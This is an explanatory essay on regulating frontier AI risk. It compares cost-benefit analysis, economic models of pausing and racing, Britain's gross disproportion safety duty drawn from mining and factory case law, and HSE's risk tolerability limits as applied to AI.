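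These recommendations are too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, Jones calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that risk, a gain worth only 30% of a year's GDP. Yet the recommended spending is almost 16% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 1.6 years of GDP in total. The error arises because the risk formula counts ten years of spending, while the welfare formula subtracts only one year's sacrifice. If the sacrifice counts in all ten years, the best amount is zero or very close to it in every row of the table except the last, where it is a few percent of GDP.

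The baseline rests on a very pessimistic assumption about how much risk money can remove, so the correction does not show that AI safety is a bad buy. Jones assumes that spending a full year of US GDP, about $28 trillion, would remove only half of the removable risk. If each dollar were 20 times as effective, optimal spending in the corrected calculation would be about 1.5% of GDP a year, or some $420 billion. The correction also leaves the $100,000 figure unchanged, since that figure does not depend on the model. At that value, a measure that lowered every American's risk of death by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth about $33 billion.

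### A case for spending more now

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are much more optimistic than Jones about how far spending can reduce risk. They propose a ten-year package against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they estimate would cost less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a global catastrophe, defined as at least 5 billion deaths, by at least 0.1 percentage points. On Jones's baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 points, a twentieth as much.

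The philosopher Toby Ord estimates the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these estimates imply about a 17% chance of at least one catastrophe, or 1.85% per decade. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the average American would have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

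The rest is ordinary regulatory arithmetic, with cautious figures at each step:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million people, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

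The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, and that part alone is worth $517 billion. With figures that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest estimate is that the package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a thousand versions of our world that fit the present evidence and arguing that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgment. On their cautious figures, the package would fail the cost-benefit test if it cut the risk by less than about 0.06 points. Most of the money would go to defenses against disease and at most $10 billion to AI safety and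 governance, so the result for the whole package does little to show whether AI safety in particular deserves more. However, that $10 billion would need to lower the risk by only about 0.0015 points to pay for itself.

Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving future generations out. Longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent the lives of trillions of people. This argument could justify taxes so heavy that voters would reject them, even for tiny reductions in risk. CBA is based mainly on what living people would pay for their own safety, so the policies it supports rarely cost them much more than they would choose to pay. Shulman and Thornley think a government that followed CBA would remove almost as much existential risk as a strictly longtermist one.

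### Pacing, safety research and racing

Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks only how much to spend on making it safer. Slowing development, however, would delay the benefits of AI. In a 2024 paper, Jones found that if AI lowers mortality from other causes, fairly large risks can be worth taking to get it. In 2026, several economists tried to work out the benefits of slowing down.

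Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Some of the risk builds up each month that a model of a given ability operates. The rest comes with each step to a stronger model, however slowly the lab takes it. Delay without safety research therefore increases the risk, since it adds months of exposure and removes none of the steps. If the lab does safety research in the meantime, delay can greatly reduce the risk, because each discovery lowers the risk from every later model.

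The numbers come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, AI developed at full speed goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance that humans lose control. Gan tests a policy in which the lab spends a year on safety research alone before resuming development. Compute doubles every six months, so after a year the lab can match its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

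Gan does not put the two sides into the same units, but they can be compared roughly. Suppose the true risk at full speed is only 5%, and the policy removes the same proportion of the hazard. The risk then falls by more than four percentage points, which at $100,000 a point is worth over $400,000 to each American. Even if AI services were worth as much as the whole economy is today, 13% of five years of those services would be worth about $55,000 per person.

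That margin disappears if safety research doesn't work. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk. Nobody has measured this effect, and Gan chose the figure to match the AI Futures Project's guess that a strict safety regime would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan also shows that if research is too unproductive, a regulator's limits could be impossible to meet. In Gan's example, a regulator caps the monthly risk at about 5% across the industry and allows at most a year's delay, so that a rival cannot catch up. Without any safety research, the last model would carry about 57 times the permitted risk, so the lab must halve the risk nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all compute on safety, or about 17 months in total, and the lab has 30 months. No policy can meet both limits if research is less than 57%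 as productive as assumed, and Gan's policy requires it to be about 69% as productive.

A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), examines where a lab should find extra computing power for safety. Taking it from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research delays both better models and the day when that research ends and its chips become free for customers. In Gan's baseline, taking compute from customers sacrifices less if they will receive more than 63.5% of it after development finishes. But one frontier lab's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of compute spending going to things other than paying customers, and at that level slowing research sacrifices less. The lab should also do more of its safety work early, when the results can protect more of what follows. With a budget of 11.5% of the services customers would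 receive during the 18 months, early safety work cuts a starting risk of 75% to 51%, or one of 25% to 14%.

Both papers assume that the lab does as the regulator says. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead studies two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a steady speed. Once the firms are ahead of the threshold, they risk a disaster that would end both firms' profits. When they are level with each other and only slightly ahead of the threshold, under some conditions both pause. They race when they are far ahead, because extra risk grows more slowly the further ahead they are, so a short pause would give up profit and make them little safer. Greater danger, faster progress in safety and more patient firms all favor pausing, but racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as AI.

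These firms count only their own lost profits. A regulator that also counted the deaths would want them to pause in many cases where they would race. More competition may widen the gap between what the firms do and what the regulator would want. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that when an industry with a fixed pool of resources splits into more firms, it shifts resources from safety toward speed.

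Self-interest alone is sometimes enough to keep a country from racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium. A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if it loses safely, where *W* is the advantage of winning, so racing can gain it at most *W*. If *W* is 0.1 and a disaster would leave the country with nothing, it should not race when the risk of disaster is above 10%, even if racing would turn certain defeat into certain victory. If *W* is close to 1, a country may accept a far greater risk.

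### Lives, incomes and missing benefits

Critics object to valuing lives in money at all, and the method is weakest when the risks are large. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death implicitly values a statistical life at $10 million, but cannot pay the $5 million this implies for avoiding a 50% chance. Gan's scenarios, with risks of 75%, lie far outside the range where evidence supports the $10 million figure. The problem affects Shulman and Thornley's package less because it lowers each person's risk by a small fraction of a percentage point.

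It is also unclear whether a death in a catastrophe should count the same as any other. Shulman and Thornley suggest it should count for more, because the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UK Treasury have both recommended a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents. Health economists, however, often place a lower value on life. If a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, the benefit of the package falls to $412 billion, barely above its cost. At $50,000, an older figure that US researchers still cite, the package costs more than the benefit it provides.

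A second objection is that CBA ignores who gains and who loses. A rule that costs poor families $1 billion and saves shareholders $1.1 billion passes. The 2023 circular let agencies give more weight to people with low incomes. Under its suggested formula, a dollar for someone on half the median income counted for about $2.60. Kenkel commented that the draft no longer described standard CBA. Cordes also opposed including fairness in the total, because readers could not then tell whether a rule passed because it was efficient or because of the weights. Cordes would publish the unweighted result, show separately who gains and loses, and let politicians weigh the two. Leiserson (2026), in *Reforming regulation*, proposes dropping the CBA requirement for tax and transfer rules, where the total matters little because they mainly move money from some people to others.

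Cordes's proposal suits frontier AI reasonably well. Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so weighting would have little effect on the value of preventing it. Weighting matters more for lesser harms. If a safeguard reduces fraud against pensioners but makes a model slower for software companies, the public should see both effects.

Analysts may also apply a double standard to costs and benefits. A company can document its spending on a safety measure with invoices, but there is no such record of the losses from an attack that didn't happen. Governments can make this imbalance worse. In *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026), Farber accuses the Trump administration's agencies of overlooking major benefits of the rules they are repealing, and in *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (2026) he calls the Environmental Protection Agency's claimed savings from repeals a "house of cards". The executive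 order that restored the 2003 circular also told agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. An AI safety rule would have to meet that condition even if its benefits were ten times its costs.

Defenders can fairly answer that these are departures from CBA, which requires agencies to treat a benefit lost through repeal the same way as a benefit gained through a new rule. Anyone can use the published analysis to show that an agency has broken this principle, which would be much harder to show if an official had decided by instinct.

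The charge that CBA favors inaction is harder to answer. If analysts cannot put a number on a benefit, they may list it beside the total, but it still counts as zero in the total. The costs of an AI safety rule are mostly wages, chips and delays, which are easy to price, while its largest benefit may be a slightly smaller chance of something that has never happened. The 2003 circular warns that net benefits can mislead when important effects have no monetary value assigned to them. Analysts can instead ask how large the missing benefit would have to be to justify the rule. Some economists, following Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", think that extreme risks can make the calculation unusable.

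Defenders of CBA reply that it can also require action, as Shulman and Thornley's package shows. On this view, governments spend too little on catastrophes because they have not done the calculation. Part of the reason is that Executive Order 12866 requires an analysis when an agency proposes a significant rule, but generally not when it does nothing. A regulator can therefore decline to propose a rule for frontier AI without having to show that the harm it allows is smaller than the cost of preventing it.

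## The duty to act unless the cost is grossly disproportionate

Under British safety law, a company that creates a risk must take every practicable measure to protect people from it, unless the company can prove that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This duty applies even if no regulator has written a rule about the particular danger.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

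The test comes from a court case about a mining accident. A timberman, who propped up tunnels for a living, died when a hidden defect caused the side of an underground roadway to fall. His widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's state-owned mines. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner who failed to do so was liable unless they could prove that preventing the failure had not been "reasonably practicable", according to a summary by a legal charity, CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017).

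Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has a defense only by proving that the two are in gross disproportion, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

The Board lost because it had never weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it. More than half of the existing roads already had artificial support, but its officials had not considered whether to support this one. Elliott and Appleby note in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* that Asquith mentioned the lack of evidence about the size of the risk and the sacrifice. The court therefore set out a test without having to decide how much money would have been too much.

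### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the same idea to employers generally. Section 2 requires them to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and section 3 extends the duty to anyone else their work may affect. Parliament did not define the phrase. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces much of the Act, took the definition from *Edwards*, and the textbook chapter *Reasonably practicable* confirms that civil cases from before 1974 still shape how lawyers read the phrase.

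Breaking the duty is a crime. Companies face unlimited fines, and since 2009 courts have been able to imprison individuals for up to two years. Prosecutors need only show that the employer exposed people to a material risk, meaning one that is not trivial or fanciful, even if nobody was hurt. The employer must then prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The House of Lords placed this burden on employers in a 1968 factory case and took the same approach to the 1974 Act in 2008, as the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011).

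The European Commission thought the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" let employers off too lightly and argued that it conflicted with European law. McDonald's *So far as is reasonably practicable* reports that the European Court of Justice rejected the challenge in 2007 because the Commission had not made a clear enough case.

According to Elliott and Appleby, deaths at work have fallen from more than 650 a year when the Act became law to below 200. They credit the Act with some of the fall but accept that other social and economic trends may have contributed. The gross disproportion test may not explain even the Act's share of the fall, because the Act also brought inspections and criminal penalties, which could have accompanied a different test.

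### How a company shows that it has done enough

Safety specialists call the duty ALARP, short for "as low as reasonably practicable". The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses Britain's nuclear sites, tells its inspectors how to judge whether a company has met it. The October 2025 edition of ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* describes a test that the government has been planning to redefine.

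The operator of a plant whose machinery runs on flammable hydraulic fluid, for example, would first work out who could be hurt, how likely a fire is and how bad it could be, at every stage of the plant's life from construction to demolition. The operator would then compare its precautions with relevant good practice, meaning the controls that the regulator accepts as normally enough in similar circumstances. For well-understood dangers, this comparison may be all the operator needs.

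If it is not, the operator must explain what more it could do and why it shouldn't do it. ONR expects the operator to consider the safest option first, which here is replacing the fluid with one that doesn't burn. The operator may move to the next option, such as keeping less fluid on site, only if it can show that replacement would be grossly disproportionate. Engineered protections such as automatic sprinklers come after that, and procedures that depend on staff following instructions come last. The operator must also consider partial measures and combinations, because rejecting the best option doesn't excuse it from taking the next best.

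When the evidence is thin, it matters whether a company starts with the safest option or the cheapest. A company that starts with the safest must pay for it unless it can find reasons to spend less, while one that starts with the cheapest needs reasons to spend more.

ONR treats the final comparison mainly as a matter of reasoned judgment. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously not. Cost-benefit analysis can help with the cases in between, but the company can never rely on it alone, or use it to excuse poor engineering, justify breaking another legal duty, or defend a risk that the regulator considers intolerable regardless of cost.

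### Relevant good practice

Good practice lets an inspector and a company agree on most precautions without calculating anything. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) settles what counts as good practice through discussion with employers, trade unions, professional bodies and suppliers. The strongest source is an Approved Code of Practice. If a company on trial has not followed the code, it will lose unless it shows that it complied with the law in another way. Regulators' guidance carries less weight, national and industry standards carry less still, and well-established unwritten industry customs carry the least.

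Stricter controls that only a few companies have adopted may be best practice, but HSE does not require other companies to copy them until it has evaluated them and recognized them as good practice. A company may also choose a different method if it can show that its method is at least as safe.

HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) warns that companies may have to do more than follow good practice when one accident could harm many people and the accepted standards do not fully cover the situation. For new or unusual technology, ONR treats any existing good practice as a starting point and expects the company to justify the rest of its decisions in detail.

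A company that knows more about a risk than the rest of its industry may have to do more to reduce it. *Baker* concerned workers in knitting factories who had lost some of their hearing. An official code of 1972 set a limit of 90 decibels for a working day and acknowledged that some people could suffer damage below it. The Supreme Court held, by three to two, that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. But two large employers, Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, had understood by early 1983 that noise between 85 and 90 decibels was harming some of their workers. The court held them liable in negligence for failing to provide ear protection from 1985, while less well-informed employers were not held liable.

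### What may count as a cost

Companies have an incentive to make safety look expensive, so regulators restrict what they can include in the analysis. The table combines ONR's rules with those in the *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views circulated by the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA).

| Item | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Buying, installing and running the measure, and training staff to use it | Counts |
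| Profit lost in a shutdown needed only for the measure | Counts |
| Profit lost in a shutdown that would have happened anyway | Does not count |
| Income that the company will still earn, but later | Only the interest and any extra running costs count |
| Features beyond what the measure needs | Do not count |
| Costs that fall on other people | Do not count |
| Savings from the measure, such as fewer repairs | Reduce the cost |

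The cost in this rule is therefore narrower than in social CBA, because it covers only what the company itself gives up.

An oil company that stops pumping for a month still has the oil to sell later, but an AI developer that holds back a model for a month may lose much of that month's income for good, because competitors keep improving and the model will be out of date just as soon. The developer could count the income it would never recover as a cost of the delay, but not income from sales that would only be postponed.

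Whether a company must adopt a measure can also depend on how it counts savings. Suppose a measure costs £150,000, prevents £10,000 of expected injury and saves the company £10,000 in expected damage to its plant. Suppose also that a cost is grossly disproportionate when it exceeds ten times the benefit. If the company subtracts the saving from the cost, its net cost of £140,000 exceeds the limit of £100,000 and it may refuse. If it counts the saving as a safety benefit, the limit rises to £200,000 and it must pay the £150,000. HSE prefers the first method but allows the second, which favors safety.

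A company cannot use a lack of money as an excuse. The Court of Appeal explained in *R v Howe*, in the late 1990s, that a small firm's workers would otherwise face greater danger than a large firm's. ONR also holds every company to the same standard, although it accepts that limited means can sometimes affect how soon a company can do the work. Under this rule, OpenAI's operating losses would not justify omitting a safeguard.

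### How large is gross?

No court has fixed the ratio of costs to benefits above which costs are grossly disproportionate. The best-known figures come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, who gave evidence at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. He suggested a ratio of up to three for risks to workers. For risks to the public, he suggested about two where the risk was low and about ten where it was high.

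HSE calls these figures rules of thumb and has not produced a formula to replace them. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's now-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major hazards, set a factor of at least one, and possibly two, for the smallest risks that needed attention, rising to at least ten for risks bordering on intolerable. UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026) recommends a factor of ten for every pipeline whose operator has not already established its own.

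The 2004 checklist shows how to turn a factor into a spending limit. A chemical plant will operate for 25 years, and each year it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. HSE valued a death at £1.25 million, a serious injury at £140,000 and a slight injury at £11,000. If the company could remove the risk completely, the benefit over the plant's life would be:

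1. Deaths: 20 × £1.25 million × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,250
2. Serious injuries: 40 × £140,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £1,400
3. Slight injuries: 200 × £11,000 × 0.00001 × 25 = £550

The total is £8,200. Because the explosion would be so severe, the checklist applies a factor of ten, which makes the limit about £82,000. A company that wants to use a smaller factor must justify it.

These values are old. UKOPA's 2026 guide puts the value of preventing a death at about £2.5 million, and if the values for injuries have doubled too, the limit is now £164,000. That is still low for a plant whose failure could kill 20 people, because an explosion is so unlikely that the expected number of deaths over 25 years is only 0.005.

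The calculation also leaves out discounting. HSE discounts costs at 3.5% a year but safety benefits at only 1.5%, because it expects people to value their safety more highly as they grow richer. At 1.5%, the original benefit falls from £8,200 to about £6,800 and the limit to about £68,000.

The estimated frequency of explosions matters far more. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 a year, the limit before discounting is £820,000. Under the checklist, companies should therefore test their assumptions before refusing to act. If the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a company that applies a disproportion factor of ten doesn't have a compelling case for refusal until the cost is about 30 times the benefit. The extra factor of three doesn't apply if the company has already used the most pessimistic inputs.

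### Reasons for favoring safety

One reason to require safety measures that cost more than their estimated benefit is that estimates of rare accidents are poor. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors that an estimate of an accident's frequency could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose a company estimates that a measure would prevent £1 million of harm, but the true figure is equally likely to be £10 million or £100,000. The average of those two figures is £5.05 million, about five times the company's estimate, so a disproportion factor of five would correct the error.

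But the correction is unnecessary if the analyst has already averaged over the whole range, as in a Monte Carlo simulation, and excessive if the analyst has chosen a pessimistic figure. HSE asked for "cautious best estimates" before inspectors applied the factor, so it may have counted some of the allowance for error twice.

Another reason is that some harm is permanent. The minister who introduced the 1972 noise code wrote that "hearing lost in this way cannot be recovered". A company can usually remove a safeguard it turns out not to need, and HSE accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a danger is smaller than people thought. But if the company wrongly refuses a safeguard, it may discover its mistake only after someone has died. This is a good reason to act early, while the evidence is still coming in, but a weaker reason to pay extra to reduce a risk that everyone already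 understands, since the value placed on preventing a death should already reflect its permanence.

Many of the people at risk also did not choose to be. A worker can ask for higher pay or move to a safer job, but someone living beside a chemical plant may get nothing in return for the danger. The usual value of preventing a death comes from studies of what people would pay to reduce their own risk on the roads. They might demand much more to accept a danger that a stranger imposes on them for profit. Locke's factors partly fit this argument. His factor for high public risks is about three times his factor for workers, but his factor for low public risks is smaller than the one for workers.

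Finally, the company that must pay for a safeguard usually also estimates its benefit. Suppose a measure would prevent £2 million of harm but the company reports £1 million. Under ordinary CBA it could refuse to spend more than £1 million, and people would lose protection that was worth buying. With a disproportion factor of three, it must spend up to £3 million. A company that knows the factor can report an even lower figure, though, so the factor works only if inspectors check the estimates. The 2004 checklist for inspectors includes looking for inflated costs and missing benefits.

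If the factor is meant to correct for poor estimates and biased companies, it should be largest where the evidence is weakest. Locke's factors for the public depend instead on how high the risk is, and an operator may understand a high risk very well. A factor that rises with risk makes more sense as a matter of fairness, because it directs more protection to people who already face unusual danger, even when the same money would prevent more deaths if spread over a larger population.

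### Lives lost elsewhere

Economists object to gross disproportion, as they do to any overspending on one danger, because the money could save more people elsewhere. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* accordingly recommends that departments use consistent, evidence-based values for preventing deaths.

In the invented example of identity checks for customers who want advanced help with biology, the medium version was the better choice under CBA. The strict version cost another $90 million and prevented five more expected deaths. A developer under a gross disproportion duty would have to consider the strict version first. Compared with doing nothing, its benefits exceed its cost, so the cost isn't disproportionate. Moving from the medium version to the strict one costs 1.8 times the added benefit, so the developer would still have to choose the strict version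 if the threshold for gross disproportion were a factor of two.

That step costs $18 million for each life it saves. If a road agency could save a life for $10 million, the same money would save nine people there instead of five, so the duty would lead to four more deaths.

The figure of four lives lost is right only if the money would otherwise go to road safety. The developer might otherwise spend the $90 million on chips or return it to shareholders. Spending it on identity checks could still harm some people's health indirectly, because companies pass on costs through higher prices or lower wages, and poorer people tend to have worse health. But the loss would probably be much smaller than four lives.

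The objection is stronger where safety money comes from a fixed budget. Elliott and Appleby give the example of the National Health Service, which values treatments partly by how much money Parliament has provided. If safety law makes a hospital spend ten times the usual amount to prevent one death, the hospital must treat fewer patients. They conclude that the courts' refusal to consider a company's means cannot sensibly apply to public bodies. A private company can also set its safety team a fixed budget, but it could not use that budget as a defense. It would have to fund every measure whose cost was not grossly disproportionate.

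Defenders can also reply that the factor sets an upper limit, and that many useful measures cost far less. The potential waste grows with the factor. The most expensive measure a company must adopt saves half as many lives as the same money would at the usual price if the factor is two, and a tenth as many if it is ten.

Spending that looks wasteful may also be justified if the developer has underestimated the danger. Suppose attackers are twice as likely to succeed as the developer thinks, and strict checks would stop twice as many attacks. The extra $90 million would then save ten people, at $9 million each, and ordinary CBA would favor the strict version too. The case for gross disproportion therefore depends largely on whether developers tend to undervalue safety. If their estimates are sound and the money would otherwise fund safety elsewhere, the economists are right that the gross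 disproportion test leads to more deaths.

### Whether the law requires gross disproportion

British regulators treat the test as settled, but higher courts have been less clear. In *Marshall v Gotham* in 1954, the House of Lords considered the death of another miner in a roof fall, this time caused by a rare geological fault that nobody knew how to detect. The judges held that the owner did not have to prop up every roof. Lord Reid thought that an employer must take a practicable precaution unless doing so would be unreasonable in all the circumstances. The props would have been expensive, provided only partial protection and created a false sense of security. Lord Keith doubted that comparing risk with sacrifice was enough to settle the matter.

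The question came up again in *Baker*. In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Smith had said that there must be "at least a substantial disproportion" before an employer could refuse a precaution. In the Supreme Court's leading judgment, Lord Mance called this "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". He thought the law simply required an employer to show that it had done all that was reasonably practicable.

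Elliott and Appleby quote the remark as a rejection of gross disproportion, but Lord Mance was criticizing the word "substantial". Anyone who rejects that standard would presumably also reject "gross", which is more demanding. The remark does not bind later courts, because Lord Mance had already decided the case on the meaning of "safe" and did not need to decide what was reasonably practicable.

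The remark also had limited support. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary (2011), Lord Dyson agreed with the result in a separate judgment, and Lord Saville agreed with both judgments. But on reasonable practicability, Lord Dyson adopted only the two paragraphs before the one containing the remark. Of the two dissenters, Lord Kerr said that an employer must prove gross disproportion, and Lord Clarke endorsed that part of his judgment. Later in 2011 the Court of Appeal left the question open in two criminal cases under the 1974 Act. ONR still relied on *Edwards* in 2025.

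Elliott and Appleby would go much further than Lord Mance. They argue that a criminal conviction should require a worse failure than a civil claim for damages, because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They suggest that a company should be guilty of a crime only if it refused a measure that would have saved a life for less than about £500,000, a third of the £1.5 million then used in transport planning. The disproportion factor would then be one-third, and a company could lawfully refuse many measures whose benefits exceeded their costs. But they acknowledge that the employer has to prove that it did everything reasonably practicable. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a safeguard was worth its cost, which makes the argument for a lower threshold much weaker.

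Some other countries have written the test into statute. Australia's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 and New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 define "reasonably practicable" by listing what a company must weigh. The company first considers how likely the harm is, how severe it could be, what people know about the danger, and what they can do about it. Only then does it consider cost, "including whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk". A separate law places a similar duty on Australian rail operators, who must eliminate risks so far as is reasonably practicable, according to *Meaning of Duty to Ensure Safety SFAIRP* (2021), a guide from the national rail safety regulator, ONRSR. In Ireland, the energy regulator applies the British approach to pipelines.

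The Australian and New Zealand acts both include the gross disproportion test in their text, so a judge there could not dismiss it as only an interpretation of the statute. But neither act gives a disproportion factor, so a company in either country, like one in Britain, has to judge for itself how much a court would expect it to spend.

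## Limits on risk that hold whatever the cost

Return on investment, social cost-benefit analysis and gross disproportion all allow a company to run a very high risk if removing it costs enough. Suppose a worker has a 1 in 20 chance of dying on the job each year. At £2.5 million per death prevented, removing that risk is worth £125,000 a year, and with a disproportion factor of ten the employer must spend up to £1.25 million. If making the job safe would cost £2 million a year, and stopping the work would cost even more in lost profit, the employer may carry on, though many people would say the work should stop.

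HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) gives two reasons for an upper limit on risk. The first is that everyone has a right to some level of protection, whatever other people would gain by taking it away, which leads to a cap on each person's chance of dying. The second is that some consequences are too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", which leads toward rules that ignore probability.

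### The tolerability framework

HSE developed its framework for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to the other hazards it regulates. The framework sorts risks into three regions. An unacceptable risk rules out the activity, whatever its benefits, unless the operator can reduce the risk. People will put up with a tolerable risk for the sake of the benefits, provided the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that HSE would not usually ask for further reductions, although the operator must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

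| Region | Worker's chance of death per year | Chance for a member of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million |

A separate limit covers accidents that kill many people at once. HSE regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people is expected more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a study of the oil and chemical plants on Canvey Island. Parliament discussed the danger there, and ministers decided it was barely tolerable after improvements.

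The limits for individuals rarely make a difference in practice. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers in farming, forestry and related trades died at work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction. Both rates are far below the limit of 1 in 1,000.

Frontier AI might be an exception. Toby Ord estimates a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI over a century, and Jones's baseline uses a 1% risk over a decade. Both come to roughly 1 in 1,000 a year. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk would be ten times the limit for the public. Even if five developers contributed equally, each would impose a risk of twice the limit.

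The limit for large accidents is harder to apply to AI, because HSE says it applies directly only to major industrial installations. If the permitted frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an accident that killed a million people would be once in 100 million years. Nobody could show by watching a new technology operate that it met that standard.

HSE allows exceptions to its limits, such as letting firefighters briefly face intolerable risks to save lives. Outright bans are also rare. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, because exposure was so hard to control. But HSE also justified keeping the ban by arguing that, with alternatives available, controlling the risk would take disproportionate effort. A ban is much easier to defend when people can get most of the benefit another way.

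Cost can also affect where HSE sets a limit. When a council considers new housing near a chemical plant, HSE advises against most significant developments if a resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year. This is ten times stricter than its general limit for the public. HSE explains that refusing permission for new homes is cheaper than making existing developments safer. By the same reasoning, a government could set a stricter limit for an AI model that nobody has built yet than for one that hospitals already depend on.

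### Why meeting the ALARP duty is not enough

Under British law, the ALARP duty does not depend on these regions. As ONR explains, a company can do everything reasonably practicable and still leave an unacceptable risk. The employer at the start of this section has met the duty even though the worker's risk is 50 times the limit. A company can also breach the duty when the risk is broadly acceptable, for instance by refusing to buy a cheap guard for a machine.

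ONR turns the framework into nine numerical targets for nuclear sites. Each has a Basic Safety Level, above which the risk is unacceptable, and a Basic Safety Objective, below which it is broadly acceptable. When a risk is above the Basic Safety Level, ONR expects urgent action. If it judges the risk from an aging plant intolerable, it expects the operator to shut the plant down unless there is no safer alternative.

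ONR can insist on this because nuclear sites need a license. HSE describes its own numbers as guidelines to apply with common sense. In an industry without licenses, a company that had done everything reasonably practicable could continue to run an unacceptable risk unless the government banned the activity.

### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider how companies and regulators could set such limits for AI. Each limit would pair a probability with a severity of harm. For example, a regulator might say that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack causing $10 billion of damage by more than 0.1 percentage points.

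The regulator must first decide what the limit covers. A limit on one kind of accident should be stricter than a limit on all of them together. The US regulator of rocket launches used to cap the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast at 30 in a million each, then replaced those caps with a single cap of 100 in a million for all three together. The period the limit covers also matters, because a limit on harm within 12 months would miss a biological weapon that took three years to build.

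For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that the model adds. But it is unclear what the model should be compared with. If every developer assumes that its competitors are about to release something just as dangerous, each can conclude that its own model adds almost no risk, and all of them will release their models.

Regulators have mostly set the permitted level of risk by copying limits from other industries, but those limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. Some rules lower the permitted probability faster than the number of deaths rises. The Dutch nuclear limit, for example, is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people and 1 in 10 million, a hundred times lower, for one that kills 100.

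Koessler and colleagues think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry. Costs and benefits can therefore influence where the limit is set, even if a company may not use them to justify exceeding it later. The advantage over ordinary cost-benefit analysis is that the regulator can set the limit before the company has a finished model and a sales forecast, when it is less tempting to call a risk acceptable.

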